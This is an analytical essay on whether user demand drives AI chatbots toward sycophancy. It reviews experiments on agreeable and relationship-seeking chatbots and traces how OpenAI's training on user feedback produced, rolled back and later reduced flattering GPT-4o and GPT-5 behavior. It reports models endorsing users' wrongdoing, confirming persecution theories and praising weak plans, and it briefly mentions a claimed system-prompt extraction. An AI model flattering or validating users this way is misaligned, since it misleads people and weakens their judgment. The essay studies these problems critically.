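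Finally, models should improve fastest where answers are easy to check. If someone found a quick and reliable way to score business advice, labs should start training for it soon afterward, without new demand from customers. If labs instead waited until customers would pay more for good advice, that would support the demand view.

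## Whether users want flattery and companionship

Market demand can push a company toward flattery only if users prefer it to what they would get otherwise. Experiments on this seem to conflict. In several, people rated an agreeable chatbot higher and were more eager to use it again. In another, with about 1,500 participants, people slightly preferred the less agreeable of two chatbots. Much of the conflict probably comes from which chatbots the researchers compared. Users find an agreeable chatbot more attractive when the alternative condemns them than when it already agrees with them most of the time.

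### Agreement compared with criticism

Cheng and colleagues, whose final paper appeared in *Science* in March 2026, first measured how often 11 models side with users. They used about 3,000 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and about 6,500 statements describing harmful acts such as forging a signature. They reported that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans".

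The 49% figure is a gap in percentage points, not a ratio, and Stanford (2026) applies it to the advice requests and Reddit posts together. On the advice requests, human advisers endorsed the user in 39% of the answers that took a clear position. The figures for individual models in an earlier version of the paper by Cheng and colleagues average 87%, which is 48 points higher and more than twice the human rate. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. People never did, because the researchers had picked only posts whose writers Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong.

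The human answers came from popular Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, and may be harsher than a friend's. The 39% therefore describes one group of advisers and doesn't show how often a good adviser should agree.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to find out how people react to agreement. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the results for one of the imagined-dispute experiments and for the live chats.

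| Measure | Effect of agreement, imagined disputes | Effect of agreement, real conflicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the model's integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Willingness to use the model again | +13% | +13% |

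In the live chats, the 13% rise in willingness to return was about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. In the remaining experiment, believing that a person had written the reply raised participants' willingness to return by 0.67 points. Agreement raised it by 0.96 points, so it mattered at least as much as whether the adviser seemed human.

These results show only that people prefer approval to condemnation. In the live chats, the researchers told the comparison chatbot to politely treat the user's behavior as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A frank adviser would often say something between approval and condemnation. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison. When they tried neutral replies, people often read them as approval.

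When given the same conversations, commercial models such as GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users about as often as the agreeable chatbot did. The experiment therefore compared something close to an ordinary commercial chatbot with an unusually critical one.

### A neutral alternative

For *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly about a personal matter with three unlabeled chatbots in random order. One agreed with the user, one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and one questioned the user's views. All three had the same instructions on tone. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 273 people (54.6%) picked the one that agreed with them.

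Of the other 227 people, 125 must have chosen one of the two remaining chatbots and 102 the other, because no other split fits the reported test statistic. At least a fifth of the participants must therefore have preferred the chatbot that questioned them. They tended to say it gave the most objective advice, while those who chose the agreeable one more often said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

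The preference for agreement lasted beyond a first conversation. In a separate trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 Americans either used no chatbot or discussed personal topics with one of the three types every other day for three weeks. Those who used the agreeable chatbot consistently found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. They also felt increasingly understood, although the chatbot kept no memory of earlier sessions.

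By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. They were also a little less satisfied with their social lives than people who had used the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. The researchers attributed part of this difference to people comparing the chatbot with their friends, since it made them feel nearly as understood as their friends did.

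### More agreement than usual

John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* tested whether people want more agreement from chatbots than they already get. In March 2026, 1,510 American adults each faced ten of 30 decision tasks, such as investing money, estimating a tax bill or dividing $3 with a stranger. They first indicated which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after chatting for about three minutes with one of two chatbots. Instructions made the baseline chatbot resemble ChatGPT, and the more sycophantic one had an added instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning. About 62% of the baseline chatbot's arguments supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% of the other's.

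Participants liked the additional support slightly less. On five-point scales, with average ratings of about 3.5, they rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked participants whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task, and gave a random 1% of them their choice. About 65% wanted the same one, and the extra sycophancy lowered that share by 1.5 percentage points.

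That last difference could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about three points to no change. The experiment is better evidence that people did not strongly want more flattery in these tasks than that they disliked it.

The choice of language model had a larger effect. Half the chats used GPT-4o and half used the newer GPT-5.2, which participants rated 0.18 points more useful and were 5.6 points more likely to choose again. That is nearly four times the effect of the extra sycophancy, and in the opposite direction. For tasks like these, a company would bring back more users by building a better model than by making its current one more agreeable.

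Extra agreement also made the advice less useful. Talking to the baseline chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which suggests they learned something from it. The more sycophantic chatbot had no clear effect on their choices.

### What people like about an agreeable answer

Users seem to like agreeable chatbots more for making them feel understood than for their advice. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people discussed a personal situation with an agreeable or a neutral chatbot. They thought the agreeable one gave considerably more emotional support and recognition of their strengths, but no more practical information.

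Steve Rathje and colleagues found a similar division in their experiments, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. Sycophantic chatbots made participants' attitudes more extreme and certain, while disagreeable ones made them less so. Participants thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. In the third experiment, the researchers traced people's enjoyment mainly to validation and the more extreme attitudes mainly to a one-sided choice of facts.

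Consistent with this, Conlon and Schwardmann found in the decision tasks that the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a developer could keep the part of sycophancy that users enjoy and leave out much of the part that misleads them. For example, the model might tell someone with a weak business plan that they clearly worked hard on it, then explain that the sales forecast has no basis.

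A friendly tone may also produce some of the trust that agreement does. In one of the imagined-dispute experiments, Cheng and colleagues wrote half the replies in a warm, personal style. Agreement raised trust in the model's integrity by 0.61 points when the reply was plain, but by almost nothing when it was warm. The estimate is imprecise, and tone made no comparable difference to the other measures. Tone also didn't change how much agreement affected people's view of the conflict, so a plainer style would not make a one-sided answer less misleading.

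### Companionship over a month

Companion behavior needs a separate test, since a chatbot can act like a friend without agreeing with the user. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found a pattern in the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B model that corresponds to seeking a relationship through humor, expressions of emotion, personal disclosures and signs of interest in the user. They made five versions of the model by adding or subtracting different amounts of this pattern. A multiplier, λ, sets the amount, from −1 for the most formal version to +1 for the most relationship-seeking, and 0 leaves the model unchanged.

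They then assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. On scales of 0 to 100, people rated the relationship-seeking versions an average of 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the versions that avoided a relationship, but didn't rate them more helpful.

Appeal peaked at λ = 0.5. People liked the most relationship-seeking version less, even though its answers remained coherent in a separate check. Kirk and colleagues compare this with the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. A chatbot that claims to have life experiences may cause similar discomfort.

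The advantage also faded. People rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only four points more by the twentieth. They tired of the friendly versions while warming to the formal ones. If the decline was steady, the advantage would still have been about 9.5 points at the end of the first week, so a week-long A/B test, such as Meta runs on its AI characters, would miss most of the drop.

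Kirk and colleagues used psychology's distinction between *liking* something (the pleasure it gives) and *wanting* it (the desire to seek it out). The two usually go together, but in addiction people may want something more while liking it less. The researchers measured wanting partly by how sad people felt when the conversations ended. Sadness was six points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and grew faster with them, although much of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. People who had used these versions were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

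For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell. The AI's relationship-seeking behavior led to about one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people exposed to it, or one for every 11 when they also discussed emotional topics. In the largest group, 45% of participants, liking and wanting rose together. The month of relationship-seeking conversations had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

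Participants in this trial felt less understood over the month, whereas those in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues felt more understood over three weeks. The British participants talked to their chatbot more often, and many of them discussed public policy instead of their own lives. The trials also varied different traits of the chatbot, friendliness in one and agreement with the user in the other. The appeal of agreement may last longer than that of displays of friendship, but no trial has compared the two directly.

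### Ratings of real conversations

Experiments with paid participants can't show how people rate chatbots in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had chosen to rate with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, replace the user's own moral judgments, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. In some, Claude had confirmed elaborate theories of persecution, and in others it had written complete romantic messages and told users when to send them.

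In a broader sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations, the most common of the three severe problems, the potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. But for each of the three problems, users gave a thumbs-up to moderate and severe cases more often than to conversations in general.

Ratings were lower when users had acted on Claude's words and regretted it. Some had sent messages Claude had drafted, then came back to write things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Conversations in which users had acted against their own values were much less likely than average to get a thumbs-up, but those in which users had come to believe something false were still more likely than average to get one. Most of the users with false beliefs expressed no regret, presumably because they still held them.

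People who rate conversations aren't typical users, and each rating covers the whole exchange. A user may have enjoyed the detailed help and barely noticed the flattery. Sharma and colleagues also couldn't tell how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

Ratings like these also reach training only indirectly. Sharma and colleagues took a reward model that had been trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers and used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses to each of 360 invented prompts. The share of disempowering responses did not change much, although the raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have suggested an increase. The people who decide how to turn ratings into a reward can therefore weaken a preference that users express, though this reward model didn't reverse it.

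### Whether a preferred middle level fits the results

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current chatbots may already be close to users' "bliss point", the amount of validation they like best. If people prefer a middle level of agreement, they could favor the more agreeable chatbot in one experiment and the less agreeable one in another.

| Experiment | Less agreeable option | More agreeable option | Topic | Which people preferred |
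| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheng and colleagues | Condemns the user's behavior | Agrees about as often as commercial models | Personal conflicts | More agreeable |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Stays neutral or questions the user | Actively agrees | Personal matters | More agreeable (55% of people) |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Resembles ChatGPT | Has an added instruction to support the user | Mostly economic decisions | Less agreeable, by a little |

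A simple model makes the idea testable. Let s be the percentage of a chatbot's arguments that support the user, and let s* be the percentage the user likes best. The user's rating falls as s moves away from s* in either direction:

rating = c − k(s − s*)²

Here c is the highest rating the user would give, and k measures how much the user cares about the level of agreement. Given two chatbots, the user prefers the one whose level of agreement is closer to s*, so the user prefers the more agreeable one only if s* is above the midpoint between their two levels.

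The two levels in the decision tasks were 62% and 77%. People slightly preferred the lower one, so their average preferred level, s*, should be below the midpoint of 69.5%. For the live chats by Cheng and colleagues, suppose the critical chatbot was near 0% and the agreeable one near 100%. People preferred the agreeable chatbot, so s* would be above the midpoint of about 50%. An s* of 65%, for example, fits both experiments.

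The experiment with a neutral chatbot is harder to fit. If neutrality is 50% and the agreeable chatbot was at 80%, the midpoint is 65%, and the people who chose agreement could have a preferred level (s*) of 68%. If the agreeable chatbot was at 95%, their s* would have to be above 72.5%, which is too high to be consistent with the average in the decision tasks. In that case, s* would have to vary by topic, which is plausible because someone describing a quarrel may mainly want to feel understood, while someone estimating a tax bill wants the right number.

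It would also have to differ between people. At least a fifth of participants chose the chatbot that questioned them. An average preference for moderate agreement can hide one group that wants support and another that wants an argument.

A middle level therefore fits all three experiments, but partly because the model allows s* to vary. The tiny differences in the decision tasks could also mean that k was close to zero there, so participants didn't care much how agreeable the chatbot was. A better test would give the same people five levels of agreement on both personal quarrels and questions with right answers. Only Kirk and colleagues used enough levels to see a peak directly, and they varied companionship rather than agreement.

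In all three cases where researchers compared their chatbots with commercial ones, people preferred the version closer to what companies already sell. Cheng's agreeable chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial models did. Conlon and Schwardmann wrote their baseline to imitate ChatGPT, then found it comparable to the average of 102 other models. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the median model released in 2025 had a λ of 0.28, and people liked the version at 0.5 best of the five they tested. Companies may have adjusted their models to what users like, as the demand view predicts, but users may also have come to like what they are used to.

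A peak in users' preference for flattery would limit how far market demand can push a model. The earlier calculation of how flattery could build up over several releases assumed that more flattering candidates always retain somewhat more users. If users have a preferred level, that advantage shrinks as the model approaches it and reverses beyond it. Selection for retention would then raise flattery to the preferred level and hold it there. That level could still be well above what an honest adviser would provide.

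### Ratings, return visits, payment and reflection

Researchers have measured momentary ratings far more thoroughly than any other form of preference. People usually rate agreement above criticism or neutrality, and moderate friendliness above formality, but their ratings don't keep rising as agreement or friendliness increases.

Researchers have measured repeat use mostly by what people say or choose at the end of a conversation. Cheng asked participants how likely they were to return. Ibrahim and colleagues had participants pick a chatbot they would like to continue with, and Conlon and Schwardmann gave the choice a small chance of taking effect. In the trials that lasted several weeks, the researchers set the schedule, so attendance is weak evidence of who would have returned unprompted. Companies have better data, such as Meta's on heart reactions and retention, although heart reactions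 don't measure agreement.

None of these experiments measured willingness to pay. The closest measure came at the end of the month-long trial, when participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot. Of those who had talked to it for a month, 44% did, about twice the rate among people who had used it only once. Goodbyes were most common with the moderately relationship-seeking version, but they were also common with the most formal one, so the relationship-seeking versions as a group had no clear advantage. Spending a few minutes on a goodbye also doesn't show that a participant would pay for a monthly subscription.

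The lack of data on payment is a serious gap in the demand view. An extra 0.6 points on a seven-point scale could mean many more subscriptions or none. A company deciding whether to make its chatbot franker would want to know how many customers it would lose if the chatbot agreed with users slightly less than it does now. The experiments mostly tested larger changes, or changes in the other direction.

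Evidence about what users want on reflection is indirect. Before any conversations, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what support they would want in a personal situation, either from an AI or from someone close to them. People wanted much more emotional support and validation from someone close than from an AI, but about the same amount of practical information from both. Yet most participants in the later experiment chose the chatbot that agreed with them, largely for the understanding that people had said they wanted from friends. They may have discovered that they liked getting it from a chatbot, or they may have given in to something they hadn't asked for.

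Some Claude users' regrets are evidence for the second explanation, but they come from rare and extreme cases. A lack of regret doesn't settle the question either, because people who have accepted a false belief don't know they have anything to regret.

A more direct test would tell people how an agreeable chatbot affects its users and then ask them to choose again. Cheng and colleagues came close to this at the end of the live chats, when they told participants whether the chatbot had been set to agree or disagree with them, but only after collecting the ratings. They suspect that preferences would shift once people could see the sycophancy, much as people lose trust in a confidant whose praise turns out to be insincere.

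## How user feedback entered OpenAI's training and launch decisions

The fullest record of how a company responds to user preferences comes from OpenAI. Between 2023 and 2025, ChatGPT's users came to influence what the company measured, what it rewarded in training and which models it launched. Some OpenAI staff objected each time.

Most of the inside detail comes from two newspaper investigations. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), in The New York Times, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), in The Wall Street Journal, quotes an internal memo and people who had worked on the models. *As Google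 Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces the Journal's report at length. OpenAI has also published its own explanations, which cover fewer decisions but put the company on record.

### Counting users

Nick Turley joined OpenAI in the summer of 2022 to help it develop commercial products, after working at Dropbox and Instacart. In early 2023, he told the Times, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use of ChatGPT. "This was controversial at the time," he said. Until then, a project was considered a success if it impressed people, as the image generator DALL-E did. Researchers asked why it mattered whether anyone used a project.

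The product staff won that argument. Counting visits gave managers a number for comparing models, though it doesn't by itself change a model. By April 2025, when Turley was overseeing an update to GPT-4o, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, defended the measure, arguing that people return to a product they find useful.

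Market demand also influenced OpenAI through hiring. After ChatGPT's success, OpenAI hired thousands of people, many from technology companies that try to keep users on a screen. Because its customers and staff changed at the same time, it is hard to tell how much each change affected its decisions.

OpenAI soon had evidence that frequent use could be a bad sign. In the fall of 2024, its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often, so the finding doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them. But if success is measured by the number of daily users, these people count as successes whether or not ChatGPT harmed them.

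### Training on millions of choices

Users also began supplying part of the reward. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. The Journal, citing people involved in training, reports that it did this millions of times a day and that OpenAI turned the choices into a training signal. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". One person described training a model to match users' preferences in these comparisons, after which "you can stick it into your algorithm and max out the score."

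Training on user feedback is RLHF with different raters. For InstructGPT, researchers chose the raters and told them what to look for. ChatGPT's users prefer one answer over another for their own reasons, and they judge answers to questions they wrote themselves. Shapira and colleagues suspected that the bias toward agreement would be worst under that condition, and strong training could amplify even a slight bias.

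Before GPT-4o's release in May 2024, versions that OpenAI had trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on its internal tests of science and reasoning. The company then put an anonymous version on Chatbot Arena, later renamed LM Arena, where it did far better than staff had expected. GPT-4o also greatly increased ChatGPT's daily active users, which one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. OpenAI's internal dashboards showed how much GPT-4o contributed to daily use, and the company promoted the figures at staff meetings.

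Since science scores barely moved, users were probably responding to something else. That may have been a useful change a science test wouldn't detect, such as clearer emails. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that visitors to the same site also tended to prefer answers that agreed with false claims about morals or relationships. A model that learned from choices like those would probably learn some flattery too.

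According to people who worked on the model, some staff warned that relying too much on user signals could make it unsafe. Engineers continued because users liked the results. In this case, user demand prevailed over the staff's concerns, and it shaped the model through the reward used in training.

The account of LUPO comes from unnamed people, but OpenAI has confirmed the general practice. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the April 2025 update, that it teaches models partly with signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Willison (2025), a software developer, was surprised days later to learn that OpenAI seemed to have only just started using these ratings as a reward, after collecting them for years. If the Journal's sources are right, the ratings were a second user signal, added to a model that had already learned from side-by-side choices.

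### The candidate called HH

For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o from slightly different training recipes, hoping to improve its science, coding and intuition. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then tried those on users. A version that staff called HH performed best.

This resembles the earlier best-of-five calculation, but OpenAI had also changed the training, so selection wasn't the only cause. The company's account differs in places from that of the employees who spoke to the Times.

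| Question | OpenAI's published account | Employees' account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What changed in training? | A new reward for thumbs ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward signal | Training gave too much weight to conversations that users liked |
| What did the A/B test show? | The small group of users who tried the model liked it | Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return each day |
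| What did the testers object to? | Some said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy | The Model Behavior team found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to praise users, and opened a Slack channel about sycophancy |
| Why did OpenAI launch it? | Users who tried it had responded well | Performance figures outweighed the team's judgment |

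The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had over the years helped turn a cautious, robotic assistant into a warm one. Accounts differ on whether the team named sycophancy before the launch or said only that HH felt off. If it named sycophancy, OpenAI overrode a specific warning about behavior its own Model Spec told models to avoid; otherwise, the company ignored a vaguer doubt. The accounts may differ less than they seem to, since people could have described the same problem as one of tone or of flattery.

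OpenAI's account supports the view that which behaviors get trained depends on measurements, because it describes a gap in the company's tests. The employees' account supports the view that it depends on market demand. Both sides have reasons to prefer their own account, since a company can forgive itself more easily for an accident, and staff who objected would like others to know they were right.

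OpenAI acknowledges that it had to choose between its testers' doubts and good results from users, and that it gave more weight to the user results. The disagreement came before the launch, and the company released the model that its measurements showed users preferred. This is a fairly clear case of market demand prevailing in a conflict with developers, and the evidence for it doesn't depend on anonymous sources.

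### How safe changes can add up to a flattering model

OpenAI also said each change in the update had looked beneficial alone, but the combination may have tipped the model into sycophancy. The earlier business plan example shows how this could happen. In that example, criticism of the weak plan had a total reward 0.40 higher than praise. Suppose the starting model praises the plan half the time, β, the penalty for drifting from that model, is 0.1, and three teams each propose a change that reduces criticism's lead by 0.15. These numbers are invented.

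| Changes included | Lead of criticism over praise | Share of praise after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.40 | 2% |
| Any one | 0.25 | 8% |
| Any two | 0.10 | 27% |
| All three | −0.05 | 62% |

Each team would find that its own change raised the share of praise by about six percentage points, and might accept that in return for better memory or fresher facts. Together, the changes raise it by 60 percentage points, more than three times the sum of their separate effects. This can happen without anyone reducing the weight on accuracy, if a new signal rewards praise enough.

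Testing the whole update is therefore essential. OpenAI did test it, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy, and the A/B test showed only that users liked the update. The company was researching emotional reliance and how models mirror their users, but hadn't made that research part of its launch process.

### Complaint, rollback and the version that came back

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, April 25, 2025, and Altman announced that it had improved GPT-4o's "intelligence and personality". Users complained at once. One mockingly asked whether a café that served soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

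By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the original prompt, which included an instruction to match the user's "vibe". The prompt was probably a minor cause, since OpenAI later wrote that prompts affect a model's answers less than training does.

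The rollback is harder to attribute to a single cause. The A/B test had favored HH, so OpenAI would have kept it if it had followed only its test results. But the most vocal users hated it, the episode was embarrassing, and OpenAI's staff could see that the model was breaking a published rule. Any of these might have been enough to prompt the rollback.

OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March. On X, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost recent gains in mathematics, science and coding. Both researchers and many paying customers value those gains, so the choice doesn't show whether market demand or researcher push mattered more. It does show that, even during a scandal about flattery, OpenAI cared more about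 keeping those abilities than about avoiding flattery.

In its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would replace one measure of market demand with another, though probably a better one. Users who regretted sending a message ChatGPT had drafted could lower the long-term measure, but users who went on believing false praise would still raise it.

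### A veto for developers, and a less agreeable model

On May 2, OpenAI promised that problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty could stop a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. This formally gave developers the power to block a launch, which they had lacked in April. OpenAI also planned to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let volunteers try some models early. According to the Journal, it declared a "code orange" over sycophancy around the same time and devoted more staff and resources to the problem.

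User feedback had a larger effect on training. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI had the model respond to conversations like those on ChatGPT, scored each response for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

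OpenAI had put a norm against flattery directly into the reward, and flattery fell sharply for both free and paying users. The similar results for the two groups fit a safety norm, which shouldn't depend on who pays. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, objects that a model trained this way may learn to flatter in ways that are harder to notice. The results from real traffic partly answer this objection, but an automatic grader that misses subtle flattery in training could also miss it in use.

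Staff had warned about user signals before the April update, with little effect. OpenAI devoted resources to similar concerns and addressed them in training once the public had seen the problem. Researchers diagnosed the problem and supplied the remedy, but their influence seems to have depended on the company's embarrassment or its fear of losing users.

GPT-5 also includes a *router*, a system that decides whether a quick model or a slower reasoning model should answer. OpenAI trains it continuously on when people switch models, how often they prefer each response, and measured correctness. Even with a reward against flattery, users' preferences could therefore still affect which model answered them.

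Many users found GPT-5 cold, and Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. GPT-5, the less agreeable model, remained the default, so most people still got the behavior the developers had chosen.

### From Code Orange to code red

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI released an update to its default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that this work led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards, and introduces a new test for emotional reliance.

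The same month, Turley declared another "Code Orange", this time over growth. The emergency in the spring had been over a model that flattered users too much. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack told the Times that Turley described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said the new, safer version of ChatGPT, which was also less agreeable, wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

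The goal for daily use didn't specify any behavior, so a faster or more reliable chatbot could have met it. But Turley linked the shortfall to the safer model, and changes to ChatGPT's character soon followed. By mid-October, Altman had said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Users could choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly". OpenAI said in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026) that, when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, it took account of feedback from users who preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

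Demand therefore influenced a behavioral target, warmth, through a product goal and direct feedback, and the role of direct feedback is on the record. A model can be warm without agreeing with the user. The choice of personalities also included an option for people who wanted candor, so OpenAI wasn't simply moving everyone back toward GPT-4o.

Altman also announced that adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI had banned developers from using its models for "adult content" in 2021, after an internal argument about Replika, a companion app that ran on its technology. Some staff thought it was too risky to supply an app whose users became so attached to it, while others thought adults should be free to decide for themselves. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and the ban lasted about four years. Because OpenAI's own staff had been divided, the ban's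 reversal wasn't purely a victory of customers over researchers.

In December, Altman sent the "code red" memo that postponed work on advertising and other projects. He also gave a direct instruction about training, writing that the company's first priority was to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and that it should be "at the top of things like LM arena".

This written instruction from the chief executive is the best evidence that managers at OpenAI told staff to train for what sells, because it names something that goes into training. Earlier claims relied on people's memories or on guesses about what a sales target would require. Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, publicly defended the code red as "a way of forcing company focus", according to Fortune's *What OpenAI's code red will accomplish* (2025).

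The memo doesn't order anyone to make ChatGPT more flattering. Tangermann suggests in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* that OpenAI was willing to accept more sycophancy for engagement, but Altman reportedly thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of user signals. OpenAI said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced feedback against expert review. Those limits may work, but trying to lead LM Arena means training for whatever its visitors prefer, as OpenAI had done with GPT-4o.

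According to the Journal, the memo favored one side of an old dispute. The head of products, Fidji Simo, and the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wanted more resources for ChatGPT, while researchers put advanced technology first. A spokeswoman denied any conflict, saying that OpenAI plans to spread the benefits of more general AI through wide use of AI tools. Executives also overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 to improve it. This shows that executives controlled the schedule, but the improvements those employees wanted apparently didn't include making the model less flattering.

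The emphasis on ChatGPT didn't keep OpenAI ahead. In August 2026, Altman told TIME that the company had fallen behind in both product direction and pretraining research, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026).

### User signals and tests in 2026

OpenAI also used feedback to test its 2026 models on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, introduced in May as ChatGPT's default model, made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant in difficult conversations of this kind. In September, OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra made any error in such conversations and whether it repeated the one the user had reported. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra did substantially better on both measures than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

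An error report can be checked, whereas a thumbs-up may show only that the user was pleased. Customers identify the problem, and developers decide what counts as a correct answer. Using feedback this way should encourage less flattery than rewarding responses that users like. But it misses errors that users don't notice, and it is unlikely to catch much flattery, since few people will report praise for something like their business plan as a factual error.

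GPT-5.5 Instant also asked fewer unnecessary follow-up questions when users wanted casual advice. A company that cared only about keeping people in conversation would have little reason to make that change. The model drew more on users' past chats, files and email, in line with Altman's call for personalization. Personalization can make answers more useful, but OpenAI had found in 2025 that remembering information about users sometimes made a model more sycophantic.

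Developers' standards play a larger part in testing than they did in April 2025. For Astra, OpenAI simulated long conversations in which users tried to draw the model into emotional reliance, and measured what share of its messages followed company policy. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also trained Astra on many examples of how to apply the Model Spec, and says the model shouldn't encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age.

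thezvi's *GPT 5.5*, a newsletter commentary on an earlier model, criticizes OpenAI's mental health tests for measuring only whether a response breaks policy, not whether it helps the person. The same criticism applies to the emotional reliance test. A model could follow the policy throughout and still tell a user that a bad plan is brilliant.

Good results on such tests also don't show how much weight users' choices now have in training, the subject of the December memo. According to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026), 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on topics including sycophancy and user retention. Investigators may find the answer in those records.

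### How far one company's record generalizes

OpenAI is unusual among AI companies. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by late 2025, and the company needed them to justify its valuation and pay for up to $1.4 trillion in data center and chip commitments. The record is also detailed because something went badly wrong. If testers at another lab had quietly stopped a flattering model before release, there would have been no public complaint or published explanation, and reporters probably wouldn't have asked about it. Public cases therefore probably make market demand seem to prevail over developers more often than it does.

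Anthropic built a test for sycophancy in 2022, about three years before OpenAI added one to its launch process. This suggests that developers at the two labs had different priorities, although Anthropic didn't yet have a popular chatbot whose users it might lose. When Anthropic later worked on relationship advice, it tested the model on conversations that users had reported, but didn't use them to reward it. OpenAI now does much the same with factual errors.

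Meta's goal of increasing engagement with its AI characters is closer to OpenAI's aims. Yet Nie and colleagues took their main reward from trained annotators, while Han and colleagues, also at Meta, rewarded predicted heart reactions. Both companies seem to face pressure to attract users, but that pressure doesn't require them to train on users' choices in the same way.

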